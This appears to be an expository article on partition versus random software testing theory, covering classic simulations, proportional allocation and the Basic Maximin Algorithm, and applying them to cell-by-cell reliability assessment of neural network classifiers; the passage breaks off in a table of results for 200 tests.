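# Partition testing theory and what it implies for verifying neural networks cell by cell

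## What are partition testing and random testing?

Partition testing and random testing are two ways to choose test inputs for a computer program. In partition testing, the tester divides all the possible inputs into groups and takes a chosen number from each group. In random testing, the tester draws inputs independently from the whole set, according to one probability distribution. Software engineers began to argue over the merits of the two methods in the late 1970s, and the resulting theory gives fairly precise conditions under which grouping helps.

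The choice matters because testers can try only a tiny sample of the possible inputs and then have to decide how much confidence the successful runs justify. Musa and Ackerman (1989) point out in *Quantifying Software Validation* that a run that succeeds and a run that fails may differ by only one input bit among thousands.

### The triangle problem

The standard small example is a program that reads three whole numbers, treats them as the sides of a triangle and prints what kind of triangle they make. Glenford Myers opened his textbook *The Art of Software Testing* (1979) with it, and Faught (2002), in a review with the same title, says it is probably the question most likely to come up in a tester's job interview. *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence* (Hamlet and Taylor, 1990) uses it to explain what a partition can and cannot do.

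The program's *input domain* is the set of all inputs it can receive, here every triple of whole numbers that the machine can store. With 32-bit numbers that makes 2^96 triples, about 8 × 10^28. A specification lists the allowed output for each input, and a *failure* is an output that breaks the specification, such as "equilateral" for the sides 5, 5 and 3. For a classifier, a failure is a wrong label. (The triangle program is already a classifier of a modest kind, with a handful of labels.)

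Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998), in *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability*, define these terms for programs that take one input, return one result and keep no memory of earlier runs, so that the same input always gets the same answer. An interactive program fits only if a whole sequence of inputs, from a fresh start, counts as a single input. Frankl and colleagues are also wary of the word "fault", because two competent teams may repair the same failure with different changes to the code and then disagree about what the fault was. Whether a program fails on a given input is a matter of fact, so the formulas below count failures.

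Testing needs an *oracle*, a person or procedure that decides whether an output is correct. In the triangle example, a little arithmetic is enough. Hamlet and Taylor think convenient oracles are rare. Their exceptions include a coding scheme, where decoding the encoded message should give back the original, and a PostScript interpreter for a colour printer, whose testers compared the pages by eye with samples from similar printers. For a neural network that labels photographs, the oracle is usually a person. A method that needs very many tests, as random testing often does, also needs an oracle that can check each output with little effort.

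The *operational profile* is the probability distribution of inputs in real use. It can be very different from a uniform distribution over the input domain. If we pick each side at random from the whole numbers 1 to 100, only one triple in 10,000 has three equal sides, but a program for a school geometry course would receive equilateral triangles every day.

### Why one input should stand for its group

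A *partition* is a division of the input domain into groups that do not overlap and together cover it. Each group is a *subdomain*. The triangle specification suggests four of them: equilateral, isosceles, scalene and no triangle at all. ("Isosceles" has to mean exactly two equal sides here, or the equilateral triangles would sit in two groups at once.)

Some popular testing methods divide the inputs into groups that overlap. Statement coverage, for example, groups the inputs that make the program execute a given statement. Every input makes it execute the first statement, so that statement's group is the entire input domain. Hamlet and Taylor note that a tester can always turn overlapping groups into a true partition by treating each intersection as a separate subdomain, though the new subdomains may not mean much.

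A tester can divide the domain more finely by using the program's code, its history, or suspicions about where it might fail. Hamlet and Taylor describe the general method as intersecting subdomains. For example, the inputs that need a certain feature can be split by whether they also exercise a data structure the programmer distrusts. The tester hopes the inputs in each subdomain are so alike that one can represent the rest. Testing is then systematic and needs only one test per subdomain.

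A subdomain is *homogeneous* if either every input in it succeeds or every input in it fails. The idea goes back to Weyuker and Ostrand's *Theories of Program Testing and the Application of Revealing Subdomains* (1980), which calls such a subdomain "revealing". The term "homogeneous" comes from Hamlet and Taylor.

Weyuker and Ostrand were trying to repair an older theory. In 1975 Goodenough and Gerhart had asked what would make a rule for choosing test sets trustworthy, and Zhu, Hall and May, in *Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy*, summarise their answer as two requirements. "Reliability" meant that all the test sets which satisfy the rule agree: if the program passes one, it passes them all. "Validity" meant that for any error in the program, at least one test set which satisfies the rule can reveal it. A rule with both properties would turn a passed test into a proof of correctness.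 Unfortunately no computable rule has both for every program. Weyuker and Ostrand added that the requirements are not even independent. If a rule is invalid for some program, then the program is wrong and yet passes every test set that the rule allows. But test sets that all give the same verdict agree with one another, so the rule counts as "reliable" for that program. (This is a private meaning of the word. In everything that follows, a reliable program is one that seldom fails in use.)

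A subdomain can easily fail to be homogeneous. Suppose the triangle program prints "equilateral" whenever the first two sides match. It then gets 5, 5, 3 wrong and 3, 5, 5 right, although both triples belong to the isosceles subdomain. A tester who chooses 3, 5, 5 as the representative misses the mistake. Afterwards one can always blame the partition, since splitting the isosceles triangles by which two sides match would have exposed the mistake. Hamlet and Taylor compare this hindsight to shooting an arrow and then painting the target around it.

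They also argue that perfect partitions are useless for testing even in principle. Inputs can be grouped by both the answer the specification requires and the answer the program prints. Each class then has a single required answer and a single printed answer, so it is homogeneous. The program is correct exactly when every class in which the two answers differ is empty. But a tester can run many equilateral triples, see the right label each time, and still not know whether the class "isosceles required, equilateral printed" has a member. Showing that all such classes are empty takes a proof that the program is correct, which would make testing unnecessary.

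Without such a proof, a subdomain may contain both inputs on which the program succeeds and inputs on which it fails, and dividing the domain may not help the tester at all. In practice, testers therefore take several inputs from each imperfect subdomain. Whether this works better than sampling the whole domain is a question of probability, and intuition is a poor guide to the answer.

### Myers against Thayer

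Chen, Tse and Yu (2001), in *Proportional sampling strategy*, trace the comparison between partition and random testing to two books. In a 1978 book on software reliability, Thayer and others recommended random testing for the final testing of a program. Myers called it "probably the poorest" method of designing test cases in his book the following year.

Myers was asking which small set of inputs has the best chance of detecting the most errors, and a random selection is unlikely to come close to the best set. The chapter on choosing test cases in the book's third edition, O'Reilly's *Test-Case Design*, still ranks random-input testing as the least effective methodology of all. The triangle numbers above give this criticism some support, since a thousand uniformly random triples would probably include no equilateral triangle.

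According to Chen and colleagues, however, random testing is simple, spares the tester the work of dividing up the domain, and allows a statistical estimate of how often the program fails. The disagreement between the two books prompted the first simulations, in 1984.

Frankl and colleagues distinguish two kinds of testing by their purpose. Debug testing looks for failures so that programmers can remove their causes. Operational testing estimates reliability, meaning how rarely the program will fail in use. Only operational testing depends on inputs that follow the operational profile.

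Some of the disagreement probably comes from this difference. Myers judged testing by the number of errors it found. Someone about to release a program may care more about how it will behave in ordinary use, and unusual inputs chosen because they are likely to cause failures are, almost by design, unrepresentative of that use.

### The formulas

Let θ be the program's *failure rate*, the probability that a random input fails. Divide the input domain into subdomains numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. Let p_i be the *operational weight* of subdomain i, the probability that an input in real use falls there, and let θ_i be the failure rate within subdomain i. An input that fails has to fall in exactly one subdomain and fail there, so

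θ = Σ p_i θ_i

where the sum runs over all the subdomains.

Now run n random tests from the operational profile. Each one succeeds with probability 1 − θ, and since the tests are independent, all n succeed with probability (1 − θ)^n. The *failure-finding probability*, the probability that the test set reveals at least one failure, is what remains:

1 − (1 − θ)^n

In partition testing the tester fixes in advance how many tests n_i each subdomain gets. This rule is the *allocation*. The same reasoning, one subdomain at a time, gives

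1 − Π (1 − θ_i)^(n_i)

where Π means that one multiplies the terms for all the subdomains together. To keep the comparison fair, both methods get the same total number of tests, so the n_i add up to n.

In random testing, the operational weights enter through θ, because heavily used subdomains receive more of the tests. The partition formula uses the allocation of tests instead of these weights. Two subdomains with equal failure rates and equal numbers of tests therefore contribute equally to the probability of finding a failure, even if users visit one constantly and the other almost never.

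The expected number of failures is nθ for random testing and Σ n_i θ_i for partition testing. Chen and colleagues call this expected number the E-measure and the probability of finding at least one failure the P-measure. When failure rates are so low that a test set rarely produces two failures, the two measures are nearly equal, and researchers often use the E-measure because sums are easier to handle than products. At higher failure rates the measures differ, because a test set that produces ten failures counts as ten toward the E-measure but only as one toward the P-measure.

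All four expressions assume that the tester draws inputs independently and may draw the same one twice, though repeats hardly matter when the domain is enormous. They don't specify the input distribution. Zhu and colleagues call random testing "representative" when its distribution matches real use and "nonrepresentative" otherwise. Much of the classical work, including that of Chen and colleagues, draws inputs uniformly, so p_i is the size of the subdomain divided by the size of the input domain.

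Testers may sample inputs uniformly because nobody knows the operational profile of a new product, the profile may shift over the years, and different customers use the same software differently. Before testing, they also have no reason to expect failures at one input rather than another. Hamlet and Taylor favour uniform sampling within a subdomain too, because any known unevenness would be a reason to split the subdomain further. These arguments are reasonable when the aim is to find failures, but they help little in estimating reliability, because the failure rate under uniform inputs can differ from the rate users experience.

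### Cells, and a small example

A *cell* is a small subdomain of a neural network's input space, such as all the images whose pixel values lie within a narrow range of one another's. *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2021) divides the input space into cells small enough that all inputs in a cell share one correct label. It then estimates each cell's failure rate, multiplies it by the cell's operational weight, and adds up the results, which again gives θ = Σ p_i θ_i. The paper cites Hamlet and Taylor's sceptical paper as an inspiration. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) extended the model. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) subdivides the input space to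 compute a guaranteed range for the probability that a network's output is safe. This work again raises the old question of what the tester gains by dividing the inputs, compared with spending the same effort on the domain as a whole.

This example uses an invented classifier whose inputs are divided into four cells. In real use, cell A receives most of the inputs and cell D receives few. In the main version, the network makes no mistakes in A and most of its mistakes in D. In the unfavourable variant, it makes all of its mistakes in A.

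| Cell | Operational weight p_i | Failure rate θ_i | Failure rate θ_i, unfavourable variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0 | 0.0125 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.002 | 0 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0 |
| D | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0 |

In the main version, θ = 0.60 × 0 + 0.25 × 0.002 + 0.10 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.12 = 0.0075, or 75 wrong labels in 10,000 inputs. In the unfavourable variant, θ = 0.60 × 0.0125, which is also 0.0075. Inputs within a cell follow the operational profile in both versions, so a user who sees only how often the network mislabels an input could not tell the two versions apart.

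## What did the first simulations find?

Suppose a tester can run only four tests on the invented classifier. In the main version, one test in each cell finds a mistake with probability 1 − 1 × 0.998 × 0.99 × 0.88, or about 0.13, and four random tests find one with probability 1 − 0.9925^4, or about 0.03. In the unfavourable variant, where all the mistakes are in the busy cell A, the probability is still about 0.03 for random testing but drops to 0.0125 for partition testing. Either method can beat the other by a factor of two or more, so the choice between them depends on which version ordinary programs resemble.

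Experiments on real programs may not compare the two methods fairly. The programs may be too small or too odd, the test data may happen to suit one method, and Zhu and colleagues add that the known faults may be unusually easy or hard to find. Duran and Ntafos (1984), in *An Evaluation of Random Testing*, avoided these problems by inventing programs, each represented only by a list of weights p_i and failure rates θ_i. A computer drew the numbers at random, put them into the formulas for the two methods, and repeated this for many lists.

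### Twenty-five subdomains with one test each

Path testing, a common ideal at the time, runs every path through the code. Duran and Ntafos treated it as a kind of partition testing in which each path has its own subdomain.

Each simulated program had 25 or 50 subdomains. Partition testing ran one test in each, and random testing ran the same total number of tests. The subdomain weights came from a uniform distribution. Each subdomain had a 2% chance of a failure rate above 98%, and otherwise its failure rate was below 4.9%. These extreme rates represent a good partition, in which a single test in a bad subdomain almost always exposes the problem. With 25 subdomains, about 60% of the simulated programs had no bad subdomain (0.98^25 = 0.60).

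Partition testing was slightly more effective than random testing for the same number of tests. On average, 32 random tests were as effective as 25 partition tests, so random testing is more efficient if a partition test takes more than 1.28 times (32/25) as much effort as a random one. Duran and Ntafos also compared 100 random tests with 50 partition tests and found the random tests more effective. They thought the 100 random tests would usually take less effort too, since nobody has to work out a partition first.

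The simulations also covered a second family of programs, in which the failure rates varied evenly between zero and some maximum, and a second measure, the expected number of errors found. Duran and Ntafos counted all the failures in one subdomain as a single error, however many tests ran into it. One test per subdomain then finds Σ θ_i errors on average. A random test hits a failure in subdomain i with probability p_i θ_i, so n random tests all miss that error with probability (1 − p_i θ_i)^n. With k subdomains, random testing therefore finds k − Σ (1 − p_i θ_i)^n errors on average. (This differs from the E-measure, which counts every failing test.)

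Duran and Ntafos also tried random testing on actual programs and concluded that it was a useful way to validate software. According to Chen and colleagues, Loo and Tsai simulated a wider range of situations in 1988 and again found random testing better under some conditions, particularly early in testing.

### Equal subdomains and the limit of 0.63

Hamlet and Taylor found it counterintuitive that the best systematic method should be so little better than the worst, so they looked for conditions that make partitioning worthwhile. They began with a model simple enough to solve by hand, in which a random input is equally likely to fall in each of K subdomains. Partition testing runs one test in each subdomain, and random testing runs K tests in total.

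To give partition testing its best chance, Hamlet and Taylor put all the failures in one subdomain. That subdomain holds 1/K of the inputs, so its failure rate must be Kθ for the overall rate to come out at θ. Only the test in that subdomain can find a failure, and it succeeds with probability Kθ. Random testing succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − θ)^K. The effectiveness of random testing relative to partition testing is therefore

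[1 − (1 − θ)^K] / (Kθ)

| Subdomains K | θ = 0.1 | θ = 0.01 | θ = 0.001 | θ = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.95 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.96 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 50 | not possible | 0.79 | 0.98 | 1.0 |
| 1000 | not possible | not possible | 0.63 | 0.95 |

The impossible entries would need a failure rate above 1 in the bad subdomain.

For small θ, (1 − θ)^K is very close to e^(−Kθ). If x = Kθ, the ratio is about (1 − e^(−x))/x, which is roughly 1 − x/2 when x is small. The number of subdomains therefore matters only in combination with the failure rate. With 50 subdomains and a failure rate of 0.00001, x is 0.0005 and random testing is 99.975% as effective as partition testing. For random testing to be 10% less effective, x must be about 0.21, which at this failure rate takes some 21,000 subdomains. This is why Hamlet and Taylor say the number of subdomains must be of the same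 order of magnitude as 1/θ before partitioning brings a significant advantage.

The product x cannot exceed 1. At x = 1, every input in the bad subdomain fails, so partition testing is certain to find a failure. Each random test misses the bad subdomain with probability 1 − 1/K, so all K of them miss it with probability (1 − 1/K)^K, which approaches 1/e, or about 0.37, as K grows. Random testing's chance of finding a failure therefore approaches 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63. In this model, random testing is always at least 63% as likely as partition testing to find a failure.

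Random testing loses the other 37% because its tests sometimes land in the same subdomain twice and leave another one empty. Empty subdomains quickly become rarer as tests are added. If partition testing runs two tests per subdomain and random testing runs the same total number, random testing's chance of hitting a subdomain that fails on every input rises to 1 − 1/e², or 0.86.

### Varying the original model

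Hamlet and Taylor then went back to the random weights of the 1984 simulations and changed one setting at a time. They varied the chance that a subdomain is bad, the number of subdomains, and the number of tests. They also varied how close the subdomains came to being homogeneous, by moving the limits on the high and low failure rates. Partition testing was always more effective, but by their reckoning random testing was always at least 80% as effective.

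The table gives some of their results for 25 subdomains. The last two columns express the effectiveness of random testing relative to partition testing, as the ratio that Hamlet and Taylor printed and as the quotient of the two probabilities.

| Setting | Partition testing | Random testing | Printed ratio | Quotient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in 1984, 2% bad subdomains | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
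| 1% bad subdomains | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| 10% bad subdomains | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Low failure rates up to 0.20 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Low failure rates up to 0.01 | 0.56 | 0.43 | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| High rates above 0.80, low rates below 0.20 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| High rates above 0.99, low rates below 0.01 | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.85 | 0.69 |

The printed ratios are probably averages of the ratio in each simulated program. Most of these programs have no bad subdomain and the two methods do almost equally well on them, which pulls the average towards 1. The quotient is more useful for comparing how often each method would succeed over many programs. For random testing it falls to 0.69 in the last row, so the 80% figure somewhat overstates its relative performance.

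The simulated figures are fairly noisy, so small differences in the table mean little. Because the subdomains' failure rates are independent of one another, we can calculate the average for partition testing exactly. In the 1984 case, a subdomain has an average failure rate of 0.02 × 0.99 + 0.98 × 0.0245 = 0.0438, and one test in each of 25 subdomains finds a failure with average probability 1 − (1 − 0.0438)^25 = 0.67. Hamlet and Taylor's simulation gave 0.75, and a later run with the same settings gave 0.68.

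Hamlet and Taylor concluded that neither the share of bad subdomains nor the degree of homogeneity matters much. They seem right about the share, but homogeneity has a noticeable effect, since the quotients drop from 0.99 to 0.69 as the subdomains become more nearly homogeneous. Most of the drop seems to come from the ordinary subdomains. When these fail on up to 20% of their inputs, 25 tests of any kind will almost certainly find a failure, so the choice of method hardly matters. When they fail on less than 1%, success depends mainly on reaching a bad subdomain.

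### Bad subdomains that users rarely visit

In all these runs, a subdomain's weight was unrelated to its failure rate. But a partition might be valuable because it sends tests to neglected parts of the domain where the program often fails. Hamlet and Taylor modelled this by giving less weight to subdomains with high failure rates. They set each weight partly at random and partly according to 1 − θ_i, and gradually increased the influence of 1 − θ_i.

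| Influence of 1 − θ_i on the weight | Partition testing | Random testing | Printed ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.83 |
| 0.9 | 0.71 | 0.48 | 0.77 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.83 |

The probability for partition testing only wobbles, as it should, since the weights don't enter its formula. Random testing gets worse, and at 0.77 its ratio is lower than in any variation of the original model. (The rise to 0.83 in the last row is presumably noise.)

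Random testing still does well in the last row, even though it has almost no chance of reaching a bad subdomain, because the ordinary subdomains fail on 2.45% of their inputs on average. Twenty-five tests in such subdomains find a failure with probability 1 − 0.9755^25 = 0.46, which is almost exactly the simulation's result. If the ordinary subdomains never failed, random testing would find almost nothing, while partition testing would still succeed about 39% of the time.

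The 1984 model has an average failure rate of about 0.04, or one failed run in 25, and few companies would release a program that fails so often. Hamlet and Taylor noticed this problem, so they also simulated programs with much lower failure rates and with *hidden* subdomains, which random inputs almost never reach.

One set of results fits a program with an overall failure rate of 0.00001 and 25 subdomains, 20 of them hidden. Twenty-five random tests find a failure with probability 0.00025. For partition testing, with one test in each subdomain, everything depends on the failure rate in the hidden subdomains:

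| Failure rate in each hidden subdomain | Partition testing finds a failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 |
| 0.1 | 0.88 |
| 0.01 | 0.18 |
| 0.001 | 0.020 |
| 0.00001 | 0.00025 |
| 0 | 0.000050 |

If the hidden subdomains fail on one input in ten, partition testing is about 3,500 times as likely as random testing to find a failure. The two methods are equally effective when the hidden subdomains fail as often as the rest. If the hidden subdomains never fail, partition testing wastes 20 of its 25 tests and is a fifth as effective as random testing. These results span a much wider range than those of 1984.

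In another experiment, Hamlet and Taylor used 24 hidden subdomains and one exposed subdomain, and let a few of the hidden ones be bad, meaning that they fail on every input. At low overall failure rates, partition testing was clearly better when each hidden subdomain had at least a 1% chance of being bad, but random testing was significantly better when the chance was 0.1%. About one simulated program in five has a bad hidden subdomain at 1%, and about one in 40 at 0.1%. In programs without one, partition testing puts 24 of its 25 tests in hidden subdomains, where they are useless.

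The verdict depends on how one scores the experiment, though. Even with a chance of 0.1%, partition testing finds a bad hidden subdomain in about 2.4% of programs. Random testing can match that average only if the overall failure rate is around 0.001 or higher. At lower failure rates, the verdict in favour of random testing makes sense for the typical program, but not for the average over all programs.

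### Looking where failures are likely

Hamlet and Taylor used the same set-up for a cleaner test of homogeneity. They compared failure rates ranging from 0.2 to 1 in the bad hidden subdomains with rates ranging from 0.9 to 1. The wider range made partition testing at most 22% less effective, and it made no difference when no more than one subdomain in a thousand was bad.

Hamlet and Taylor concluded that partition testing has an advantage only when it samples more heavily where failures can occur. A few subdomains with failure rates far above the average help more than many nearly homogeneous ones with unremarkable rates. Duran and Ntafos had considered homogeneity the important factor. Hamlet and Taylor's view seems more convincing for finding failures, because a subdomain in which every input succeeds is perfectly homogeneous, and a test there finds nothing.

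This conclusion is awkward for methods that aim at coverage, such as running every statement or trying every item in a specification, because they spread the tests without regard to where the program is likely to fail. Hamlet and Taylor expected the partitions that testers make just to divide the domain to be the least valuable for exposing failures, and remarked that such partitions were among the most trusted in practice.

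They proposed an alternative called *suspicion testing*, in which the tester concentrates on parts of the program that are likely to cause trouble. These might include a routine written by the project's least experienced programmer, one with a history of failure, one that was changed substantially late in development after failing an inspection, and one that makes a designer uneasy. The tester still runs every routine but tests the suspicious ones more. For example, if N random tests would be enough to cover every branch in an ordinary routine, a suspicious one might get 5N. The groups of suspicious routines may overlap.

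A suspicious group loses its special value once programmers have fixed the failures it exposed. The method also depends on the suspicions being right. The experiments with hidden subdomains show how much a tester can lose by running most of the tests where the program works correctly.

### Invented programs and missing costs

All these results depend on how the researchers made up their programs. Zhu and colleagues call the choice of 2% bad subdomains with failure rates above 98% "rather arbitrary", and the same goes for the uniform distribution of the weights. Hamlet and Taylor thought that distribution unrealistic, but they had no data from real programs to replace it. Their hidden subdomains are useful for showing what can happen, but we can't use them to estimate how often it does.

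Later work was more favorable to partition testing. Nair, James and colleagues (1998), in *A Statistical Assessment of Some Software Testing Strategies*, argue that some of the earlier conclusions about its inefficiency were wrong. Grindal, Offutt and Andler (2004), in *Combination Testing Strategies*, describe the conditions of the 1984 comparison as very restrictive. They also cite experiments by Reid and by Yin, Lebne-Dengel and Malaiya in which random testing did worse than every partition method tried. By 1998 Hamlet had reached a similar view. In a paper that year, Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues call random testing a surprisingly good competitor that is seldom actually better. They add that partition testing can be much better in some scenarios, but that nobody knows how common those are in practice.

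The formulas also leave out the effort of building a partition, even though the 1984 case for random testing depended on it. Böhme and Paul (2015), in *A Probabilistic Analysis of the Efficiency of Automated Software Testing*, include this effort in their model. They assume a perfect partition, in which every subdomain is homogeneous, and a systematic method that tests each subdomain exactly once in random order. A random test takes one unit of time and a systematic test takes c units, including the time spent analysing the program.

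In one of Böhme and Paul's two comparisons, the goal is to reach subdomains that together contain a share x of all inputs. They prove that random testing is expected to get there first if a systematic test takes more than 1/(e·x(1 − x)) times as long as a random one. For x = 0.9 this factor is about 4.1, so if a random test takes 10 milliseconds, random testing is expected to be faster when a systematic test takes more than about 41 milliseconds.

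That limit holds for any partition, but many partitions have a stricter one. With k subdomains of equal size, the systematic method needs 0.9k tests to cover 90% of the inputs. After n random tests, the share not yet covered is about e^(−n/k), so random testing needs about 2.3k tests. The systematic method is then faster only if each of its tests takes less than 2.3/0.9, or about 2.6, times as long as a random test, which lowers the limit from 41 milliseconds to 26. Böhme and Paul also found in simulations that systematic testing often has to be considerably faster than the general limit suggests. Its tests can be slower when the partition has a few huge subdomains and a great many tiny ones, because random tests keep landing in the huge ones.

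## When does partition testing do at least as well as random testing?

The simulations covered only programs that the researchers had made up, so they could not show how often partition testing wins in general. Weyuker and Jeng (1991), in *Analyzing partition testing strategies*, studied the formulas to find the conditions that favour each method. They found that partition testing can be better than random testing, equally good, or much worse. It does well if some subdomain has a high failure rate, and badly if the failures are in subdomains that have low failure rates and get too few tests.

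Suppose a program has 100 subdomains and the tester runs one test in each. If one subdomain holds a millionth of the inputs and every input in it fails, partition testing is certain to find a failure, while 100 random tests find one with probability 0.0001. Suppose instead that one subdomain holds 99% of the inputs and contains all the failures, and that the overall failure rate is 0.01. Then 100 random tests find a failure with probability 0.63, while partition testing finds one with probability 0.01 because it runs only one test in the big subdomain.

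If every subdomain has the same failure rate, it makes no difference where a test falls, and the two methods are equally good.

### What a tester can guarantee without knowing the failure rates

When every subdomain gets at least one test, the failure-finding probability of partition testing is at least as high as the highest θ_i. To see this, pick any subdomain j and ignore the tests in all the others:

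1 − Π (1 − θ_i)^(n_i) ≥ 1 − (1 − θ_j)^(n_j) ≥ θ_j

Random testing has no such minimum, because a subdomain that always fails may be so small that random inputs never reach it. Chen and colleagues conclude that partition testing's strength comes mainly from a good partition and secondarily from the allocation. But the minimum depends on the quality of the partition. For the invented classifier, it is 0.12 in the main version, where cell D has a high failure rate, and 0.0125 in the unfavourable variant.

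Most of Weyuker and Jeng's conditions involve the failure rates, which testers rarely know in advance. But one important condition requires only that all the subdomains have the same size and get the same number of tests. Partition testing is then at least as likely as random testing to find a failure, wherever the failures are.

Weyuker and Jeng also used this result to improve existing partitions. If a subdomain gets five tests, the tester can cut it into five equal pieces and run one test in each. The five tests are then at least as likely to find a failure as before, wherever the failures are.

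Few natural partitions have subdomains of equal size, though. Equilateral triangles, for example, are far rarer than scalene ones.

### Tests in proportion to weight

In *On the relationship between partition and random testing*, Chen and Yu (1994) removed the requirement that subdomains be equal in size. They proved that partition testing does at least as well as random testing whenever each subdomain gets tests in proportion to its size. If the inputs follow the operational profile, the same holds when each subdomain gets tests in proportion to its operational weight.

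A short proof uses the weighted inequality of arithmetic and geometric means. For non-negative numbers x_i and weights p_i that add up to 1,

Π x_i^(p_i) ≤ Σ p_i x_i

Let x_i be 1 − θ_i, the probability that a test in subdomain i succeeds. The right-hand side is then Σ p_i (1 − θ_i) = 1 − θ. Raising both sides to the power n gives

Π (1 − θ_i)^(n p_i) ≤ (1 − θ)^n

Under proportional allocation, n_i = n p_i, so the left-hand side is the probability that partition testing finds no failures, and the right-hand side is the same probability for random testing. The two sides are equal only if all subdomains have the same failure rate.

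The theorem doesn't give the size of the gain, but we can estimate it from the same formulas. For small failure rates, the probability of finding no failures under proportional allocation is about e^(−nV/2) times the probability under random testing, where V = Σ p_i θ_i² − θ² is the variance of the failure rate across the subdomains. Failure rates are usually small and their squares are much smaller, so V is tiny unless some subdomain of reasonable weight fails often. In the main version of the classifier, V is about 0.00067. With 200 tests the factor is 0.93, so the tester finds no failures about 7% less often.

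Under proportional allocation, no partition can make the probability of finding a failure more than about 1.58 times that of random testing. The expected number of failures is Σ n p_i θ_i = nθ, as in random testing, so the probability of finding at least one is at most min(1, nθ). Random testing finds one with probability at least 1 − e^(−nθ). The ratio of these bounds is largest at nθ = 1, where it equals 1/(1 − 1/e). This is the reciprocal of the 0.63 limit in Hamlet and Taylor's model of equal subdomains.

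Measured gains are well below this limit. Chen and colleagues describe an experiment on published programs with planted errors, in which the testers divided the input domain into as many equal parts as there were tests and ran one test in each. The improvement over random testing averaged about 7.5%. It reached 27% for one program and was statistically insignificant for others.

Since the expected number of failures stays the same, the whole gain comes from spreading the tests more evenly, so that fewer test sets miss every failure. *Adaptive random testing* also spreads tests out, but without a partition. The tester draws a batch of random candidates, runs the one farthest from all earlier tests, then repeats with a new batch. In a study of 12 programs that Chen and colleagues cite, this method found the first failure with far fewer tests than random testing in nine programs, up to 50% fewer.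 In the other three, the failing inputs were isolated points and the improvement was insignificant. Spreading tests evenly seems to help mainly when failures form clusters.

### Why no other rule is safe

Chen and Yu call an allocation *safe* for a program if partition testing does at least as well as random testing no matter where the failing inputs are, and *universally safe* if it is safe for every program. In 2000 they proved that proportional allocation is the only universally safe rule.

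Other rules fail because any allocation that is not proportional gives some subdomain j fewer than n p_j tests. Call that number n_j. If the only failing inputs are a few in that subdomain, the overall failure rate is θ = p_j θ_j. Random testing then finds a failure with probability close to n p_j θ_j, while partition testing finds one with probability close to n_j θ_j, which is smaller. A tester who knows nothing about the failures can't rule out this case.

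A particular program may have other safe allocations. But if its input domain is much larger than both the number of tests and the number of failing inputs, those allocations can differ from the proportional allocation only by rounding.

The guarantee can also fail if the weights are wrong. Leung, Tse and colleagues (2000), in *Test Case Selection With and Without Replacement*, point out that the tester needs only the relative sizes of the subdomains and can estimate them by drawing random inputs and counting how many fall in each. For operational weights, those inputs have to come from real use. If a tester of the four-cell classifier believes that cell A gets 50% of the inputs when it really gets 60%, cell A receives 100 of the 200 tests instead of 120. In the unfavourable variant, partition testing then finds a mistake with probability 0.72, against 0.78 for random testing.

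### Rounding and the Basic Maximin Algorithm

Proportional allocation often gives a subdomain a fractional number of tests. Chan, Chen and Tse (1997), in *On the Effectiveness of Test Case Allocation Schemes in Partition Testing*, give the example of two subdomains of sizes 64 and 36 that share ten tests. The exact shares are 6.4 and 3.6, so the tester has to use either 6 and 4 or 7 and 3. The better choice is 7 and 3 if the larger subdomain is known to have the higher failure rate, and 6 and 4 if the smaller one is.

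Without such knowledge, the tester can try to make the worst case as good as possible. Chen and Yu's *Basic Maximin Algorithm* does this with the *sampling rate*, which is the number of tests in a subdomain divided by the subdomain's size or weight:

1. Give every subdomain one test.
2. Work out each subdomain's sampling rate.
3. Give the next test to the subdomain with the lowest sampling rate, and update that rate.
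4. Repeat step 3 until no tests are left.

With ten tests for the four cells of the invented classifier, the sampling rates develop as follows.

| Tests allocated | A | B | C | D | Next test goes to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.7 | 4 | 10 | 20 | A |
| 5 | 3.3 | 4 | 10 | 20 | A |
| 6 | 5 | 4 | 10 | 20 | B |
| 7 | 5 | 8 | 10 | 20 | A |
| 8 | 6.7 | 8 | 10 | 20 | A |
| 9 | 8.3 | 8 | 10 | 20 | B |
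| 10 | 8.3 | 12 | 10 | 20 | |

The cells end up with 5, 3, 1 and 1 tests. The exact shares would be 6, 2.5, 1 and 0.5.

The lowest sampling rate matters because the expected number of failures, Σ n_i θ_i, equals the sum of each subdomain's sampling rate times its contribution p_i θ_i to the overall failure rate. In the worst case, all the failures are in the subdomain with the lowest rate. For the allocation above, the expected number is then 8.3θ, compared with 10θ for random testing. The more obvious rounding of 6, 2, 1 and 1 has a worst case of 8θ, which occurs when all the failures are in B.

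Chen and Yu proved that the algorithm gives the best possible worst case for the expected number of failures if the program has few enough failing inputs. In 2001 there was still no exact solution for the probability of finding at least one failure. Chen and colleagues conjectured that the algorithm comes close to one, because the two measures nearly agree at low failure rates.

With these ten tests, partition testing finds a mistake with probability 0.13 in the main version and 0.06 in the unfavourable variant. For random testing, the probability is 0.07 in both. Partition testing with the rounded allocation can therefore do worse than random testing, but in the unfavourable variant the difference is only about 0.01.

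If an exact proportional allocation exists for the chosen number of tests, the algorithm finds it. For the four cells, one exists at 20 tests (12, 5, 2 and 1) and at every multiple of 20. The tester can also stop early or continue past the planned total, because the allocation has the best worst case at every step.

Other ways of rounding usually also work. Chen and colleagues describe simulations that generated 40,000 nearly proportional allocations with each of six methods. The simulations averaged each allocation's probability of finding a failure over 100 arrangements of the failures, and about 99% of the allocations did better than random testing.

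### Two hundred tests on four cells

With 200 tests, the four-cell classifier needs no rounding. The table gives the probability of finding at least one mistake under several allocations.

| Allocation to A, B, C, D | Main version | Unfavourable variant |
|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 0.778 | 0.778 |
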